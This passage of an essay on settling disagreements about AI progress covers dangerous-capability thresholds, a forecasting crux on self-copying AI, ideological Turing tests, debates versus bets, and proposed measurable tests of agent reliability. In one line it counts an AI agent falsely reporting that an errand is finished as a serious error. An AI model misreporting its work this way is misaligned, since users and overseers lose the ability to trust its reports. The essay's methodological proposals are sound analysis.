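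AI companies already do part of this when they define levels of dangerous capability in advance and attach precautions to each. By early 2026, OpenAI had raised its rating for biological risk to "High" and Anthropic had adopted its third safety level. But each company decides for itself whether a model has reached a level, so a sceptic who suspects marketing has no reason to accept the decision. For FRI's crux about self-copying AI, both camps said how they would respond to a finding by METR rather than by a company. The crux describes the ability only in general terms, though, so the camps could still argue later about whether a particular test showed it.

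Caplan proposed another check in 2011, the *ideological Turing test*. Opponents of a view answer questions as if they held it, and real adherents answer the same questions. If readers can't tell the two sets of answers apart, the opponents understand the view. The test would expose critics who attack a caricature, and adherents could no longer claim that critics who pass it haven't understood the argument. FRI's participants came close to this test when they summarised each other's arguments, though their readers didn't try to guess who had written what.

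People can pass the test and still disagree, as FRI's groups did. The test has also become easier to cheat on, because a language model can write a fluent defence of either position, so participants would have to answer without one. The test doesn't commit anyone to a prediction. It is most useful before a bet or a joint experiment, when the two sides need to know what they disagree about.

### What staged debates reward

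Alexander first challenged Pinker to a public debate with an audience vote. Pinker objected that such debates reduce a complex issue to two sides and engage "the psychology of dominance", and that the result depends on who is in the audience. He had taken part in only one, which Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he didn't think the event had taught anyone much. He shared Alexander's respect for bets but thought they should be about verifiable predictions rather than which speaker an audience finds persuasive.

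His objection is sound if the vote is supposed to show who is right. Suppose the more skilful speaker wins 80% of the time, whichever side is correct. The result is then evidence about the speakers but not about the question, for which its likelihood ratio is 1. A debater who admits uncertainty or gives up a weak argument may also lose votes for it, while a forecasting tournament rewards people for admitting uncertainty they really have.

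In a debate, unlike in an essay, an opponent can press a speaker who avoids a question. Organisers could keep this questioning and drop the vote. They could require each speaker to answer "What would you expect to see by the end of 2028 if you were wrong?" and publish the answers with a date for checking them. Because Pinker prefers verifiable predictions, he would also be obliged to offer one.

### Responsible scepticism and its counterpart

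Williams proposes a standard for doubters that he calls "responsible AI scepticism". He applies it to the superintelligence perspective, his name for the view that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond any human, and that these systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Responsible sceptics may start from a low prior, since changes on this scale are very rare, but they accept how fast AI has advanced and admit that none of their arguments is conclusive. Williams therefore thinks the chance that the superintelligence perspective is right should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

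Promoters could hold themselves to a matching standard:

| What Williams asks of sceptics | What promoters could ask of themselves |
|---|---|
| Don't deny what AI can do or is clearly on track to do | Don't deny failures that persist, or claim abilities nobody else can check |
| Don't confidently predict that progress is about to stop | Don't confidently predict that it will continue at the current rate |
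| Don't assume that human abilities rest on something no machine could copy | Don't assume that a machine which passes a benchmark can do the job |
| Admit that the enthusiasts might be right, and plan for it | Admit that the sceptics might be right, and plan for it |

Promoters would also have to keep score. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions, five of which had come due by August. The Olympiad gold was the only success. The failures were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would replace radiologists, Amodei's about code, one of Musk's, and Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Prominent predictions are probably bolder than most, so the 20% success rate isn't a fair estimate of how often promoters are right. But each promoter could publish such a list of their own forecasts.

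The phrase "clearly on track" is a weakness in Williams's standard. He counts Pinker among the responsible sceptics, yet Alexander reports that in 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome GPT-3's blunders. The two men disagreed about whether the models were on track to do so. The standard also permits claims that are hard to refute, such as saying only that change will be "slower" or "more gradual" than enthusiasts expect. Moll, by contrast, named a rate of growth and a year. A prediction that progress on a named measure would stop by a certain date would break Williams's second rule but would be much easier to prove wrong.

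### Rewriting two vague claims

The Ledger marked Altman's forecast as a failure. "AI 2027" had made a similar prediction, that in 2025 coding AIs would "function more like employees", and the AI 2027 team graded that passage fairly accurate. Both verdicts are defensible because neither forecast included a measure of how many agents, doing what work, would be enough.

The sceptics' counterpart is that AI still can't be trusted with simple errands. The joint statement suggests a way to test this, since it compares AI with a travel agent, who might book an inconvenient flight to Paris but wouldn't book one to London by accident. Each claim needs a measure, a threshold, a date and a judge:

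| | "AI agents are joining the workforce" | "AI can't be trusted with simple errands" |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses, from official statistics | Serious errors in 500 errands on ordinary websites, such as booking a specified flight |
| Threshold | At least 5% higher than a year earlier, with total hours worked no lower | At least 15 errors by the best AI agent on public sale |
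| Date | Any quarter up to the end of 2028 | October 2027 |
| Judge | The government's published figure, with an economist whom both sides name now to settle disputes | Three people, one chosen by each side and the third by those two |

The condition about hours in the first claim serves the same purpose as the recession clause in the growth bet. Output per hour can jump in a slump because the least productive jobs disappear first, and nobody should count that as a success for AI. The measure can't show that AI caused the rise, so both sides have to accept that limitation in advance, or the loser will object to it afterwards. Agents might also join the workforce without raising productivity by 5%, and a promoter who thinks so should choose another measure now.

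The second claim needs a definition of a serious error, such as a wrong date, place or person, or a report that the agent has finished when it hasn't. Human assistants should do the same errands, and the judges shouldn't know who did which. If the assistants also make 15 errors, the errands are too hard to support the sceptic's point. The test also needs enough errands. If the agent's true error rate is 5%, it will make fewer than 15 errors in 500 errands only about 1% of the time. With 50 errands and a threshold of two errors, it would stay under the threshold more than a quarter of the time.

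Finally, each side should write down how likely it thinks each result is. If the promoter gives the rise in productivity a 60% chance and the sceptic gives it 10%, the rise would favour the promoter's view by 6 to 1, and its absence would favour the sceptic's by a little over 2 to 1. If both write 30%, they agree about productivity and need to find another question.
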